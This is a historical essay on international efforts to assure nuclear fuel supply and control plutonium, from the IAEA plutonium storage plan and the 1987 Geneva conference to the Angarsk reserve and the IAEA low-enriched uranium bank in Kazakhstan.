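Developing countries had meanwhile taken their case to the United Nations, where they had a large majority. In December 1977 the General Assembly declared that all states should have access to nuclear technology and materials without discrimination, under agreed safeguards, and called for universally acceptable principles of cooperation. In 1980 it decided to hold a conference to establish them. The United Nations' *Draft Report of the Conference* (1987) recounts how governments postponed it from 1983 to 1986 and then to March and April 1987, in Geneva. For years they could not agree on an agenda or on how to take decisions. They broke the deadlock in 1984 by requiring consensus on matters of substance, which allowed suppliers to block decisions, as they could in Vienna. Three days before the conference closed, the draft report's section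 for decisions was still empty, and the delegates left without agreeing on any principles.

By then most buyers had less reason to press the matter. The queue of 1974 was based on forecasts made during the oil crisis, and many of the reactors they predicted were never built. Slower growth in electricity use, rising construction costs and the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986 all reduced orders. By 1979 the US Department of Energy had lost four long-term contracts in Germany and Spain because customers had cancelled or delayed their projects. Eurodif and Urenco were adding capacity just as demand fell short, and the Soviet Union was selling enrichment to Western Europe. An American law article, *Federal Uranium Enrichment Program* (1986), concluded that the loss of the American monopoly was perhaps inevitable but that American policy had hastened it.

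This market did more for ordinary customers than the negotiations had. A utility that distrusted one supplier could sign with another, as the German utilities had done. The World Nuclear Association's *Ensuring Security of Supply in the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle* later maintained that the market had never failed to keep nuclear power running worldwide. This is an industry body's view, and it is truer of nuclear power as a whole than of individual stations, since Tarapur had to reduce its output. India found a second supplier only because Washington agreed to let France step in. A state that all the main suppliers distrusted could not count on the same help, however much uranium was for sale.

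## The plan for international plutonium storage, 1976 to 1982

A state that doubted its uranium supply could fuel its reactors with plutonium recovered from its own used fuel. From 1976 the IAEA studied how to let states do this without each building up a stock large enough for a weapons programme. States would place the plutonium they did not yet need under international control and withdraw it when their reactors were ready for it. The Agency already had a legal basis for this in Article XII.A.5 of its Statute, a provision it had never used.

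### The power to require deposits

Article XII lists the Agency's rights where it applies safeguards. Under paragraph A.5 it may approve how a state reprocesses used fuel, but only on grounds of safety and possible military diversion. It may require the state to use the recovered material for research or in reactors "existing or under construction", and to deposit "any excess" with the Agency "in order to prevent stockpiling of these materials". If the state asks for its material back, the Agency must return it "promptly", for use under the same conditions.

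Article XII.A.5 applies to material that a state recovers from used fuel or produces as a by-product, which in practice means plutonium. The Agency could compel a state to deposit this material, but the state could have it back. Under Article IX, by contrast, a member chose what to contribute but not who received it. A plutonium store would therefore have been more like an ordinary bank than the store Eisenhower had proposed, and its main problem would have been withdrawals.

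The 1956 Statute does not define "excess" or specify who decides whether a proposed use is genuine. A state that wanted its plutonium back could point to the word "promptly" and to the provision that the member, not the Agency, names the reactors. A government that wanted checks could reply that the material goes back only for peaceful use in a reactor that exists or is under construction. The Agency also holds these rights only "to the extent relevant" to a particular project or safeguards arrangement, so it could not simply demand deposits from every member and needed the plutonium states to agree on a scheme.

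### Why the idea revived

The Arms Control Association's *Equal Opportunity* lists plutonium storage among the initiatives that followed India's 1974 nuclear test. Governments also expected civil reprocessing to spread. A 1,000-megawatt reactor discharges about 20 tonnes of used fuel a year. That fuel contains roughly 200 kilograms of plutonium, 25 times the amount from which the Agency considers a bomb possible.

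The IAEA's 1977 article *International Plutonium Management* described the gap in existing controls. Safeguards required a state to account meticulously for its plutonium, but did not stop it from separating more or stockpiling it. The only large uses for plutonium would be fast breeder reactors and recycling in ordinary reactors. The Agency could not predict either with confidence, but thought a surplus would probably grow steadily for the rest of the century. Unreprocessed used fuel was a much smaller risk, though 15 to 30 countries would be producing it within two decades.

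In June 1976 the Director General set up a small working group of Agency staff to identify the legal, financial and technical issues. By late 1977 the Agency had reached some tentative conclusions. A scheme should treat all states alike and control releases for domestic use as well as for export. The states that separated, supplied and used plutonium should design it together under the Agency's auspices. The cost of a plutonium store would not be out of proportion to the Agency's existing spending, but the Agency was unlikely to build one from its own funds. A store for used fuel would cost at least ten times as much. It would also attract different customers, since many countries were eager to be rid of their used fuel for good, while owners of plutonium would want it back or want compensation.

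Another Agency study reported in 1977 that small programmes could cut the cost of reprocessing and fuel services by a factor of two or three if several countries shared plants at regional centres. Berkhout (1997) explains in *International Regulation of Nuclear Fuel Cycles* that nothing came of the idea because British and French companies won large reprocessing contracts in 1978 and 1979, and their customers could then rely on them for a couple of decades. Much of the world's civil plutonium would therefore come from plants in two countries that already had nuclear weapons.

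The Agency's staff began work on the storage study 16 months before INFCE opened, although Fischer presents the study as a result of INFCE. In December 1978 the Director General convened an expert group that any member state could join. *Proposed Alternatives for International Plutonium Storage* (de Montmollin, 1983) reports that the group spent three years working out the details of a single design. Early in 1982 some developing countries proposed a looser design, which became known as Alternative B. Three other countries responded with a design stricter than the original, Alternative A. The group finished in October 1982, according to *The Annual Report for 1982* (IAEA, 1983). Its final report contained all three designs and recommended none.

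### Excess, location and control

The experts began by assuming that states would store all separated plutonium beyond their current needs for reactors, fuel production and research. Some plutonium must be held before it is used, because a fuel plant needs a working stock and a breeder needs a complete first core before it can start. Most of a country's holding may be excess if "current" means this year's fuel, but none is if it includes a breeder that the government hopes to order in ten years. The Statute's phrase "existing or under construction" would exclude such a breeder, but does not specify how many years of fuel an existing reactor may keep in reserve.

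Choosing storage sites meant weighing the risk of theft in transit against the risk of concentrating plutonium in one place. *Purpose and Objectives for International Plutonium Storage* (Kupp, 1983) describes separated plutonium in a tank or canister as an easy target for diversion and a terrorism concern. It is safest to store it beside the plant that separates it, since every journey is an opportunity for theft. But the Agency expected production to be concentrated in Western Europe until at least the end of the 1980s, and Article IX forbids the Agency to let large amounts accumulate in any one country or region. Britain favoured leaving the plutonium near its source. In March 1982 a minister told Parliament that the government did not expect Britain to store any plutonium except what came from reprocessing there (Hansard, *Plutonium storage*).

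The designs varied widely in how much control they gave the Agency. At one extreme, as Berkhout describes them, the Agency would have continuously controlled all plutonium stocks. At the other, states would have registered their excess voluntarily and could have had it back at once. A register needs no international guards, because the owner can keep the keys. A store under Agency control could have two locks, one for the host government and one for the Agency, so that neither could open it alone. Such a deposit would take the material out of the owner's sole control, since plutonium, unlike an AI model, cannot be copied before its owner hands it over. As with the plants proposed in 1946, the only protection against the host's army would have been the warning that a seizure gave.

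### One request under two rules

The group argued most about whether the Agency could refuse to return plutonium if it doubted that the material would be used peacefully.

Suppose a country has one power reactor licensed to burn 6 tonnes of mixed plutonium and uranium fuel a year. At 5% plutonium oxide, that fuel contains 300 kilograms of the oxide, or about 265 kilograms of plutonium. The country has 1,600 kilograms in the store and asks for 795 kilograms, enough for three years, because its fuel plant is cheapest to run in one long stretch.

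Under a strict rule, the country must submit a "statement of use" giving the reactor, the fuel plant, the quantities and the dates. The Agency's staff check that the reactor is running, that its licence covers this fuel, and that the plant can process the amount in the time stated. They might well find that the country currently needs only the first year's fuel, release 265 kilograms, and hold the other 530. If a court then stops the reactor, the Agency can refuse the next release too.

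The operator has reason to object, because its plant must run three short campaigns instead of one. A long delay also costs money, since some of the plutonium decays in storage into americium, which makes it more radioactive and harder to handle. The government's larger worry is that, if the Agency's Board has the final word, a majority of other governments could withhold fuel the country already owns, perhaps over a quarrel unrelated to the reactor. A country that had turned to plutonium because it feared a uranium cut-off would still depend on foreign approval for its fuel.

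Under a lenient rule, the country asks for 795 kilograms and the Agency returns them at once. Inspectors follow the plutonium to the fuel plant and continue to account for it. But for at least a year the country has 530 kilograms more than it can use, 66 times the Agency's threshold. By the Agency's estimate, a state that had prepared could turn plutonium oxide into bomb components in one to three weeks.

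The lenient rule still has some value, because a request for plutonium with no reactor ready to use it would be a warning. The warning would be weak, though, if the country had made large withdrawals for peaceful use every few years. Under a strict rule, a government that wanted the plutonium for bombs would have to lie in a document that inspectors can check, or break into the store. Neither rule could physically stop a determined host country, but other countries would probably discover its intentions sooner under the strict one.

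### Why governments adopted no scheme

*International consensus sought on plutonium storage* set out the case for a store, which was that international control of excess plutonium would reduce the risk of proliferation without hampering civil nuclear power. The states with reprocessing programmes doubted both claims. European governments, among others, argued that safeguards and their own guards were enough protection. According to Berkhout, their underlying objection concerned sovereignty, as they did not think better security would make up for losing control over their fuel policy. Britain took part fully in the expert group, and the minister who answered Parliament described the proposals as an extension of existing safeguards, which was easier to accept than a body with power to refuse to release plutonium.

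The United States had the strongest interest in limiting plutonium stocks, but its policy was hard to reconcile with an international store. According to Fischer, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 was meant to limit and eventually end the civil separation of plutonium. A store with fair rules for withdrawal would have treated plutonium as a normal fuel. Washington also had a right of consent over the reprocessing of most fuel it had supplied, which it could use without asking the Agency's Board. A country with American fuel might have needed permission twice, first to separate its plutonium and then to withdraw it from the store. Some American officials still wanted to save the plan. Turrentine, writing from the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, asked in *International Plutonium Storage* (1983) how to make a scheme attractive to the countries that held separated plutonium.

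Most developing countries had no such plutonium, so they would have lost little immediately. They were more likely worried about the precedent. In the Committee on Assurances of Supply, they were already arguing against suppliers' power to judge each use of nuclear material, and a strict release rule would have given the Agency a similar power. Even if it treated all civil stocks alike, the scheme also left out the plutonium in the nuclear powers' weapons programmes. Under Alternative B, owners could have shown openness by depositing plutonium while keeping control of it.

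Disagreement over release seems to have done the most damage, because compromise could not settle it. Governments that feared proliferation gained little if the store had to return plutonium on demand, since inspectors already counted it, while owners had little reason to deposit plutonium they already held if the store could withhold it. A fuel bank can at least supply customers with something they don't have. The plutonium store's customers would have gained only other countries' confidence, and in 1982 few of them needed that enough to give up possession of their plutonium.

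The plan was also coming to seem less urgent. Delays to breeder reactors enlarged the plutonium surplus, which strengthened the case for a store, but fewer countries than expected built reprocessing plants. The plutonium accumulated mainly in states that already had nuclear weapons or belonged to the NPT, which other governments found easier to accept.

### The guidelines of 1997

Fischer records that the Agency's staff raised the idea of a store again in the early 1990s and again found no political will for it. By then the United States and Russia were dismantling warheads, which would release more plutonium, and civil stocks were still growing. At the end of 1995 the Agency had 11 tonnes of separated plutonium under safeguards in states without nuclear weapons, nearly 1,400 times its threshold.

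Nine countries began informal talks in Vienna in 1992: the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, Belgium, Germany, Japan and Switzerland. Japan was the chief sponsor. Its plutonium stock was growing, and it feared that others would suspect its motives. Most plutonium owners had lacked this reason to reassure other countries ten years earlier. The nine agreed on guidelines in 1997, and the Agency published them the next year as INFCIRC/549.

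Under the guidelines, each government publishes its civil holdings of separated plutonium every year, with an estimate of the plutonium in its used fuel. The figures include military plutonium once a government declares it no longer needed for defence. According to Berkhout, who wrote shortly before the talks ended, exporter and recipient must also both be satisfied about the purpose, amount and timetable of a transfer, and governments should avoid an undue increase in the number of storage sites. The United States had wanted to include highly enriched uranium, which European governments and Russia opposed, and a timetable for reducing civil plutonium stocks, which the other participants rejected. On stocks, the final text contains only a request that governments take into account the importance of balancing supply and demand.

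The guidelines kept the statement of use for exports but dropped the store, the compulsory deposit and the Agency's say over releases. Each country decides for itself how much plutonium it needs, and the other countries can see the total.

The totals did not fall as forecasters had hoped. In the mid-1990s the Agency expected the civil surplus to peak at about 220 tonnes around 2001, while one of the projections Berkhout cites showed it growing from about 150 tonnes to 250 by 2010. Britain alone declared about 140 tonnes at the end of 2023, about 24 of them foreign-owned. Japan declared about 44 tonnes at the end of 2024, with less than 9 held at home and the rest in Britain and France, so the British and Japanese totals overlap. In January 2025 the British government announced that it would immobilise its own plutonium for burial instead of making it into fuel.

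## Fuel guarantee proposals after 2003

Governments had stopped negotiating over fuel guarantees by 1987. The plutonium talks of the 1990s did not revive the subject, but concern over centrifuges later did. In August 2002 an exiled Iranian opposition group announced that Iran was building a secret nuclear plant at Natanz. IAEA inspectors visited in February 2003 and found that it was an enrichment plant. Iran belonged to the NPT and had a full safeguards agreement, yet by November the Agency had established that Iran had been developing centrifuges for 18 years without reporting the work.

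Iran's first centrifuge designs came from the network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist. In the 1970s Khan had worked in the Netherlands for a contractor to Urenco, and he took centrifuge designs home to build Pakistan's enrichment plant. His network also sold the technology to Libya and North Korea. In October 2003 Western governments stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, and in February 2004 Khan confessed on Pakistani television.

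Supplier governments had practised "restraint" in selling enrichment plants since 1978, but that policy worked only while they were the only sellers. Khan's customers could order parts from workshops in several countries. The NPT did not forbid a state to keep a plant built this way, provided the state declared it and accepted inspection. *Internationalization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (Glaser, 2009) describes the debate of the next five years as largely a response to the fear that more countries would acquire such plants. Oil and gas prices were also rising, and governments without reactors were beginning to consider nuclear power.

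### ElBaradei and Bush

Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's Director General, discussed control of the nuclear fuel cycle at the General Conference in September 2003 and in an article in *The Economist* a month later. He suggested that states allow weapons-usable material in civil programmes only under multilateral control, and confine enrichment and reprocessing to multinational plants. These limits would have applied to every state, including those that already had enrichment or reprocessing plants. In return, states would get an assured supply of fuel. He also wanted them to consider shared sites for used fuel and waste, since many countries lack the geology or the money for their own.

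In a speech at the National Defense University in Washington on 11 February 2004, President George W. Bush proposed that members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group refuse to sell enrichment or reprocessing equipment to any state that did not already have a full-scale, working plant. He also proposed that the leading exporters ensure that states renouncing both technologies could buy reactor fuel at a reasonable cost.

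Bush's plan needed no treaty and could have started at once, because only the suppliers had to agree. But it would have done little about Khan, who sold outside the suppliers' group, and it would have permanently divided states by whether they had a working plant in 2004. Japan could have kept enriching uranium, while Brazil, whose plant at Resende was unfinished, could not have counted on foreign parts to complete it. The Nuclear Suppliers Group decides by consensus and never adopted the ban. Instead, the G8 governments held off new sales one year at a time, and in 2011 the Group agreed on criteria for buyers, including NPT membership and full-scope safeguards. The speech probably affected the debate over fuel guarantees more than it affected export rules. The largest supplier had offered fuel and a ban together, and many developing states then suspected that every later offer of fuel was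 tied to a ban.

### The expert group of 2005

In June 2004 ElBaradei asked a group of experts to study multilateral arrangements. Its members came from 26 countries and met over seven months, according to the IAEA. Their report, the IAEA's *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (INFCIRC/640, 2005), compared each option with a national plant under ordinary safeguards.

The experts thought the market already gave most buyers enough security. One Finnish power station had bought uranium from mines in seven countries within two years, had it converted in three countries, and bought enrichment from three companies. A state that suppliers distrusted could not spread its purchases like this, and the group considered three levels of guarantee for such cases. At the first level, enrichment companies would promise to supply a customer whose usual enricher had refused it. This would be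 easy to arrange, but someone would have to pay for idle capacity, and a wary buyer might see the companies as a single bloc. At the second, governments would make the promise and the companies would carry it out. At the third, the IAEA would act as guarantor, either by owning uranium or, more probably, through back-up agreements with supplier states. It would step in only when a contract had failed for non-commercial reasons, and its Board would have to approve any guarantee.

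The experts also considered shared ownership, either by converting national plants or by building new ones, and had two working examples. Urenco's three governments share control of its plants through a joint committee. Eurodif enriched uranium only in France and sent the product to the partners who had helped to pay for the plant. The group thought Urenco's oversight could make it extremely difficult for one partner to seize a plant for its own use. But Khan had obtained Urenco's centrifuge technology through a job with a contractor, and the group listed leaks of know-how among the risks of joint plants. Eurodif's arrangement looks safer against such leaks because partners received uranium but no technology.

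The group expected buyers under a supply guarantee to renounce enrichment and reprocessing plants, at least for the length of the contract, and to accept the Additional Protocol. It left open how much research they could still do. It also advised against making multilateral plants compulsory. The group read Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty as allowing any state that keeps its non-proliferation promises to run a complete national fuel cycle, so a ban on national plants would change the treaty's bargain. States without nuclear weapons would probably accept a ban only if it applied to every state and came with further disarmament. The nuclear powers might also have to stop making material for weapons.

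The group therefore recommended voluntary steps, beginning with long-term contracts and commercial fuel banks. IAEA guarantees would come next, then joint ownership of existing and new plants, and perhaps one day a fuel cycle organised by region. The group admitted that earlier attempts had produced nothing tangible, but it hoped governments would now be more worried about proliferation than in the 1970s and 1980s.

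### Six designs

Governments and the nuclear industry responded with 13 proposals within a few years, according to the National Academies. The main proposals differ most in who decides whether to release fuel and in what they require of a buyer that might want its own enrichment plant.

| Scheme | Who promises | Stock or capacity | Trigger | Condition on the buyer's own enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
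| US reserve, announced 2005 | US government | About 230 tonnes of LEU | A disruption that the market cannot make good, as Washington judges it | Good non-proliferation credentials |
| Six-supplier plan, 2006 | Enrichment companies and their governments, with the IAEA as broker | Spare capacity at other companies, then reserves | A cut-off unrelated to non-proliferation | Buyer must have chosen not to enrich or reprocess |
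| Angarsk enrichment centre, 2007 | Company under Russian control | Access to Russian enrichment plants | None, since it makes ordinary sales | Buyer must have no enrichment plant |
| British assurance, proposed 2007 | Supplier governments | No stock, only advance consent to export | Buyer invokes it and the IAEA certifies the buyer | None |
| German plan, elaborated 2008 | Multinational company on a site under IAEA authority | A new enrichment plant | Director General applies criteria set by the Board | Left to the Board |
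| Angarsk reserve, approved 2009 | Russia, through the IAEA | 120 tonnes of LEU | A cut-off that is neither technical nor commercial, as the Director General judges it | None |

France, Germany, the Netherlands, Russia, Britain and the United States put forward the six-supplier plan in mid-2006. They had nearly all the enrichment capacity that served foreign buyers. A customer that lost its supply would go to the IAEA, which would check whether the cause was political and whether the customer qualified. If so, the Agency would help to arrange deliveries from the other suppliers, and reserves would be available if that failed. To qualify, a state needed the Additional Protocol and had to have chosen to buy its fuel abroad instead of enriching or reprocessing. The plan was weak because it depended on only six governments, which usually consulted one another on non-proliferation and could all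 decide against the same customer, leaving it with no other supplier.

The British government proposed a cheaper scheme, which it first called an enrichment bond. It reasoned that buyers were more likely to be refused an export licence than to face a uranium shortage. Under the bond, a supplier government would commit in advance to license exports, whether the enrichment company was public or private, once the IAEA's Director General had certified that the buyer met the conditions. Harvey's 2011 comparison of the schemes, *From Theory to Reality*, lists the conditions that the Board approved that March. The buyer must belong to the NPT and have full-scope safeguards, the Agency must have found no diversion of declared material, and the Board must have no unresolved safeguards dispute with the buyer. The buyer may not enrich the uranium further or pass it on without the supplier's consent,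 and the supplier can ask for it back if the buyer breaks the terms.

A bond of this kind would have suited the West German utilities that left American enrichment in 1979 because they feared licensing delays. It would not have helped India at Tarapur, because India was outside the NPT. No court could punish a supplier that broke the bond. Harvey argues that the IAEA's certificate would still matter, because a government that then refused a licence could be accused of acting from purely political motives. The IAEA now lists the scheme as the Nuclear Fuel Assurance but still describes it as a proposal.

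Germany proposed a new enrichment plant, never built, on land that no single country would control. A host state would cede administrative rights over the site to the IAEA, which would license the plant, inspect it and control what went in and out. Interested states would form a company to own it, and an existing enricher would supply the centrifuges without showing the other partners how they worked. This would have guarded against the kind of technology theft A. Q. Khan committed better than Urenco's arrangements had. It would also have given buyers a source of enrichment that no existing supplier could shut off by refusing a licence, although the plant would have depended on one of those suppliers for its centrifuges. But the IAEA would have had to become a nuclear regulator with its own territory, and the host's army could have seized the plant, as it could have under the 1946 scheme.

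In 2006 Japan suggested that states tell the IAEA about their stocks and spare capacity at every step up to finished fuel, so that the Agency could match them with a customer whose supply had been disrupted. The Agency would act only as a broker, but the scheme, unlike the LEU reserves, also covered fuel fabrication. In 2007 Austria proposed that all civil enrichment and reprocessing should eventually operate through an international fuel bank, an idea close to the 1946 plan. Harvey thought Austria's proposal had little chance because the Board would not interfere with the existing market.

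### The American reserve

In September 2005, Energy Secretary Samuel Bodman announced that the United States would set aside 17.4 tonnes of surplus HEU from its weapons programme and dilute it to LEU for a fuel reserve. According to a US Department of Energy notice, the fuel was for foreign buyers with good non-proliferation credentials whose supply had failed. Contractors began diluting the HEU in 2007. The National Nuclear Security Administration's *Amended Record of Decision* (2011) puts the expected yield at about 290 tonnes of LEU, with about 230 tonnes for the reserve. By Holdren's figures, the reserve would run a 1,000-megawatt reactor for more than 11 years. It also achieved a little of what Eisenhower had wanted from his pool by turning weapons uranium into reactor fuel, although the United States had already decided that it did not need this uranium for bombs.

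The US reserve offered less assurance than its size suggests. The US government owns the uranium and decides who gets it, and the IAEA has no vote on a release. Buyers who wanted a guarantee after Tarapur wanted protection against a supply cutoff by that same government.

The US government has since come to see the reserve partly as protection for American reactors. According to *Nuclear Fuel Security Act*, a summary by the investment firm Nucleation Capital, legislation that President Joe Biden signed in December 2023 told the Department of Energy to expand the reserve. The draft in the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee specified uranium produced, converted and enriched in American plants. The United States now depends on imported enrichment. GAO's *Nuclear Fuel* (2026) reports that in 2024 the country bought about 81% of its enrichment abroad, measured in separative work units,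 and that about 20% of the total it used came from Russia.

### The centre and the reserve at Angarsk

Russia set up two often-confused schemes in Angarsk, Siberia. One, the International Uranium Enrichment Centre, is a company that Russia and Kazakhstan founded in 2007. In an issue brief on the centre, NTI traces both schemes to Russia's earlier offer of a joint enrichment venture with Iran. By 2011 Russia held 80% of the centre's shares, and Kazakh and Ukrainian state companies held 10% each. Armenia then acquired a 10% stake from Russia, according to the WISE Uranium Project, a group that tracks the industry.

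The centre's shareholders get preference when it sells enrichment, and they receive dividends, but they do not get the technology. The centre has no plant of its own and arranges access to Russian plants elsewhere, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Russia's Nuclear Fuel Cycle*. Russia and Kazakhstan considered expanding enrichment at Angarsk through a separate joint company but shelved the idea in 2010, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Kazakhstan (almost) pulls out of uranium enrichment join venture with Russia* (2020). The centre is open only to states without their own enrichment plants, a condition Russia could impose because the centre is a business and did not need the IAEA Board's approval.

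In 2007 Russia proposed storing 120 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, enriched to between 2% and 4.95%, for the IAEA's use. This is enough for two full loads of a 1,000-megawatt reactor, and it could run one reactor for several years because only part of the load is replaced at each refuelling. A state whose supply had failed would apply to the Director General. Horner describes the next steps in *IAEA Board Approves Russian Fuel Bank Plan*. The buyer would pay the market price in advance, and Russia would send the uranium to the port of St Petersburg. There the Agency would take ownership and immediately transfer it to the buyer, much as Canadian uranium had passed to Japan in 1959, and the Agency would pay Russia.

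This arrangement took the decision away from the supplier. The Director General would apply fixed tests: full-scope safeguards, no finding of diversion, and no safeguards dispute before the Board. The Board would not vote on each request. Russia would pay for storage and inspection. Harvey (2010) noted in *The Low-Enriched Uranium Fuel Reserve at Angarsk* that Russia had not explained who would turn the gas into fuel assemblies, or what would happen if a reactor needed a different enrichment. The route through the IAEA might also bypass the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose rules cover sales between states.

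### The vote of November 2009

In June 2009, the Board discussed the Russian plan and a proposal for a reserve that the IAEA would own, and approved neither. Resistance came mainly from the Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of more than 100 mostly developing countries. At an NPT meeting that May, its members had rejected in principle any attempt to discourage peaceful nuclear work by calling it "sensitive". They argued that fear of proliferation should not restrict any state's right to develop all aspects of nuclear technology, and they asked for much longer consultations.

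Russia and the United States worked together to win the vote. A leaked US State Department cable, *Nuclear Fuel Banks*, instructed embassies in Board member states to seek support for Angarsk. On 23 November a Russian deputy foreign minister and a US under-secretary issued a joint statement that presented fuel reserves as a safety net. Russia's ambassador to the Agency, Grigory Berdennikov, said that the proposal did not stop any state from building its own enrichment plant.

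The Board normally decides by consensus, but on 27 November Russia asked for a vote. Twenty-three members voted in favour and eight against: Argentina, Brazil, Cuba, Egypt, Malaysia, Pakistan, South Africa and Venezuela. India, Kenya and Turkey abstained, and Azerbaijan was absent. A diplomat told Horner that the countries withholding support feared the arrangement could "erode their Article 4 rights". They worried that suppliers might later point to guaranteed fuel and ask why anyone still needed an enrichment plant, though they did not claim that the Russian text itself took those rights away. Four of the eight opponents had built enrichment plants, though South Africa had closed its own.

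The majority tried to meet the objection by declaring in the resolution that NPT rights "will in no way be affected" and by calling the reserve a back-up that must not disturb the market.

### How the duty to renounce disappeared

In 2004 Bush proposed guaranteeing fuel only to states that renounced enrichment. A year later the experts asked for that promise only for the length of a supply contract. The six suppliers replaced the promise with an eligibility rule that limited the guarantee to states that had chosen not to enrich. The Russian reserve had no such condition and did not require buyers to have an Additional Protocol. Russia told NPT members that a buyer would give up no rights, either explicitly or implicitly. The British draft of 2007 required the Protocol, but the version that the Board approved in March 2011 did not. By then the Board had also approved the IAEA's own reserve,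 which did not require renunciation either. Horner reports in *IAEA Board Approves Fuel Bank Plan* that the vote for that reserve was 28 to none.

Harvey gives two reasons for the change. First, 14 of the 35 Board members belonged to the Non-Aligned Movement, and sceptics used their influence to limit the conditions to the safeguards that NPT members without nuclear weapons already had to accept. Second, supporters accepted this because a guarantee cannot change the plans of a state that refuses to join it. If the aim was to make buyers comfortable with the market, easy entry worked better than strict conditions that drove them away.

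The remaining obligations apply to the delivered uranium. A buyer must use it for civil power and keep it under safeguards, and may not enrich it further or reprocess the used fuel. But the buyer may run its own enrichment plant, so the Agency could in principle deliver LEU to a state able to enrich it for weapons, relying on inspectors to detect misuse and on the buyer's promise. The rules exclude a state only after the Board has taken up a problem with its safeguards. Iran was ineligible under that rule in 2010, and Harvey doubted that it would have given up its centrifuges to join the scheme anyway.

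### Angarsk since the invasion of Ukraine

Russia signed the reserve agreement in March 2010 and had filled the reserve by the end of that year. The World Nuclear Association still lists the full 120 tonnes at Angarsk, available to eligible IAEA members.

The political case for the scheme has weakened. Ukraine joined the enrichment centre to secure its fuel, and around 2012 it expected deliveries from the centre and planned a fuel factory with Russian help. In 2022 Russia, home of the centre's senior partner, invaded Ukraine. Russian troops seized the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station, which Rosatom then moved to take over. Ukraine's reactor operator stopped buying Russian uranium and turned to Urenco, the Ukrainian News Agency reported. In August 2025 Ukraine imposed sanctions on Rosatom and its international network (National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine, *Ukraine imposes sanctions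 against Rosatom and its global infrastructure*, 2025). The centre's website still names Ukraine as a participant.

This was the kind of political break in supply that the planners had in mind, although here the customer, Ukraine, ended the supply. None of the guarantee schemes replaced the lost fuel. Ukraine found another seller on the market, with financial help from a friendly government. According to the Ministry of Energy of Ukraine (2026), Britain confirmed a £210 million loan guarantee in June 2026 for two years of enriched uranium from Urenco.

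Other Western buyers have been slower to give up Russian supplies. The European Union has not imposed sanctions on Rosatom, whose subsidiaries supplied around 15% of the enriched uranium delivered to the EU in 2024, according to *An uncertain future for Rosatom's nuclear technology exports* (2026), from the Polish research institute OSW. The United States banned imports of Russian LEU from August 2024 but allows waivers until the end of 2027. Russia responded in November 2024 by restricting exports to American buyers. The IAEA's Director General can still order a release from Angarsk without consulting Russia about the customer, but the uranium would have to cross Russia by rail and leave through a Russian port.

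## The low-enriched uranium bank in Kazakhstan, 2006 to 2026

The IAEA bought the uranium for the reserve it opened in Kazakhstan in 2019, holds title to it and decides who receives it. The reserve at Angarsk, by contrast, depends on its supplier, because Russia owns the uranium there until the IAEA sells it on. The Kazakhstan reserve is the closest the Agency has come to the depot described in Article IX, although the donors gave money rather than uranium.

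### Paying for it and voting on it

In September 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a private American organisation, offered the Agency $50 million towards a reserve of its own. The money came from the investor Warren Buffett, who advised NTI. The offer required IAEA members to add another $100 million and the Board to approve the plan. NTI first allowed two years for this and then, as Horner reports, extended the deadline three times, by a year each time.

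The United States pledged $49.5 million, the United Arab Emirates and Kuwait $10 million each, and Norway $5 million, according to Rauf (2015), who coordinated the Agency's work on the bank until 2012. The European Union's pledge was worth about $32 million, according to an NTI fact sheet. Kuwait's pledge, in March 2009, took the total past $100 million.

The Board approved the bank on 3 December 2010 by 28 votes to none, a year after eight members had opposed the Angarsk reserve. Of those eight, Argentina, Brazil, South Africa and Venezuela abstained, Pakistan was absent, and Cuba, Egypt and Malaysia were no longer on the Board. Ecuador and Tunisia also abstained. American diplomats had lobbied hard and allowed more time for discussion than Russia had for Angarsk.

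India, which had abstained on Angarsk, supported the bank and said it would like to take part as a supplier. It could not be a customer because it still did not accept full-scope safeguards. An American official told Horner that non-proliferation was his government's main purpose, but some other supporters saw the bank as an "insurance policy".

### Building and filling the store

Kazakhstan was the only country to offer a site. It mines more uranium than any other country but does not enrich it at home. Its Ulba Metallurgical Plant, in the eastern city of Oskemen, had handled nuclear material for decades. Negotiating the host agreement took almost three and a half years, which Rauf blames on inexperience on both sides and on the Agency's demands. The two sides signed it in August 2015, and it entered into force in January 2017.

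The IAEA's *Accord entre l’Agence internationale de l’énergie atomique et le gouvernement* (2017), the French text of its agreement with Kazakhstan, makes the bank's property immune from search, seizure and expropriation. Kazakhstan is responsible for safety and security, while the Agency may add its own locks, seals and monitoring equipment. The hazards this equipment must guard against, from bad weather to seizure by force, closely match those in paragraph H of Article IX.

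Rauf gives the agreement's term as ten years, which would run out at the end of January 2027 if counted from entry into force. If the parties do not extend it, the Agency must pay to move the uranium out of Kazakhstan. The Agency has budgeted for the bank until 2036, so it presumably expects an extension.

Buying the uranium revived an old dispute over suppliers' consent. In 2009 ElBaradei said that the Agency would buy only from sellers whose conditions did not conflict with the bank's purpose. Some supplier governments later wanted the Agency to ask their permission before selling the uranium to a customer. The secretariat refused because a government with that right could block a sale to a country whose supply it had cut off.

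The model contract for buyers still subjects the uranium to whatever conditions the Agency needs to meet its obligations to the states where the uranium originated or was processed. According to Rauf, the secretariat takes this clause to mean that the Director General alone chooses the customers, under the Board's rules. A supplier government could read it differently, and no sale has yet tested it.

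Rauf thought that buying directly from governments would be the safest way to avoid such claims. The Agency instead held an open tender, and in 2018 it signed contracts with Orano of France and Kazatomprom of Kazakhstan. It was the largest purchase in the Agency's history. Rauf had already complained that the secretariat was telling member states too little about its procurement plans. The prices remain secret. According to World Nuclear News' *IAEA buys uranium for LEU Bank*, the Agency withholds them to avoid disturbing the uranium market.

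Orano's 32 cylinders arrived on 17 October 2019, after travelling by truck, ship and train. Kazatomprom's 28 followed on 10 December, containing uranium mined in Kazakhstan but enriched at a plant in Russia.

### What the 90 tonnes refers to

The IAEA describes the stock as 90 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride in 60 full standard 30B cylinders. These figures are inconsistent. The industry limit for a 30B cylinder is 2,277 kilograms of hexafluoride, so 60 full ones would hold about 137 tonnes. About a third of that weight is fluorine, which leaves about 92 tonnes of uranium.

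| If the 90 tonnes is | Hexafluoride per cylinder | Share of the limit | Uranium in the store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hexafluoride | 1,500 kg | 66% | 61 tonnes |
| Uranium alone | 2,220 kg | 97% | 90 tonnes |

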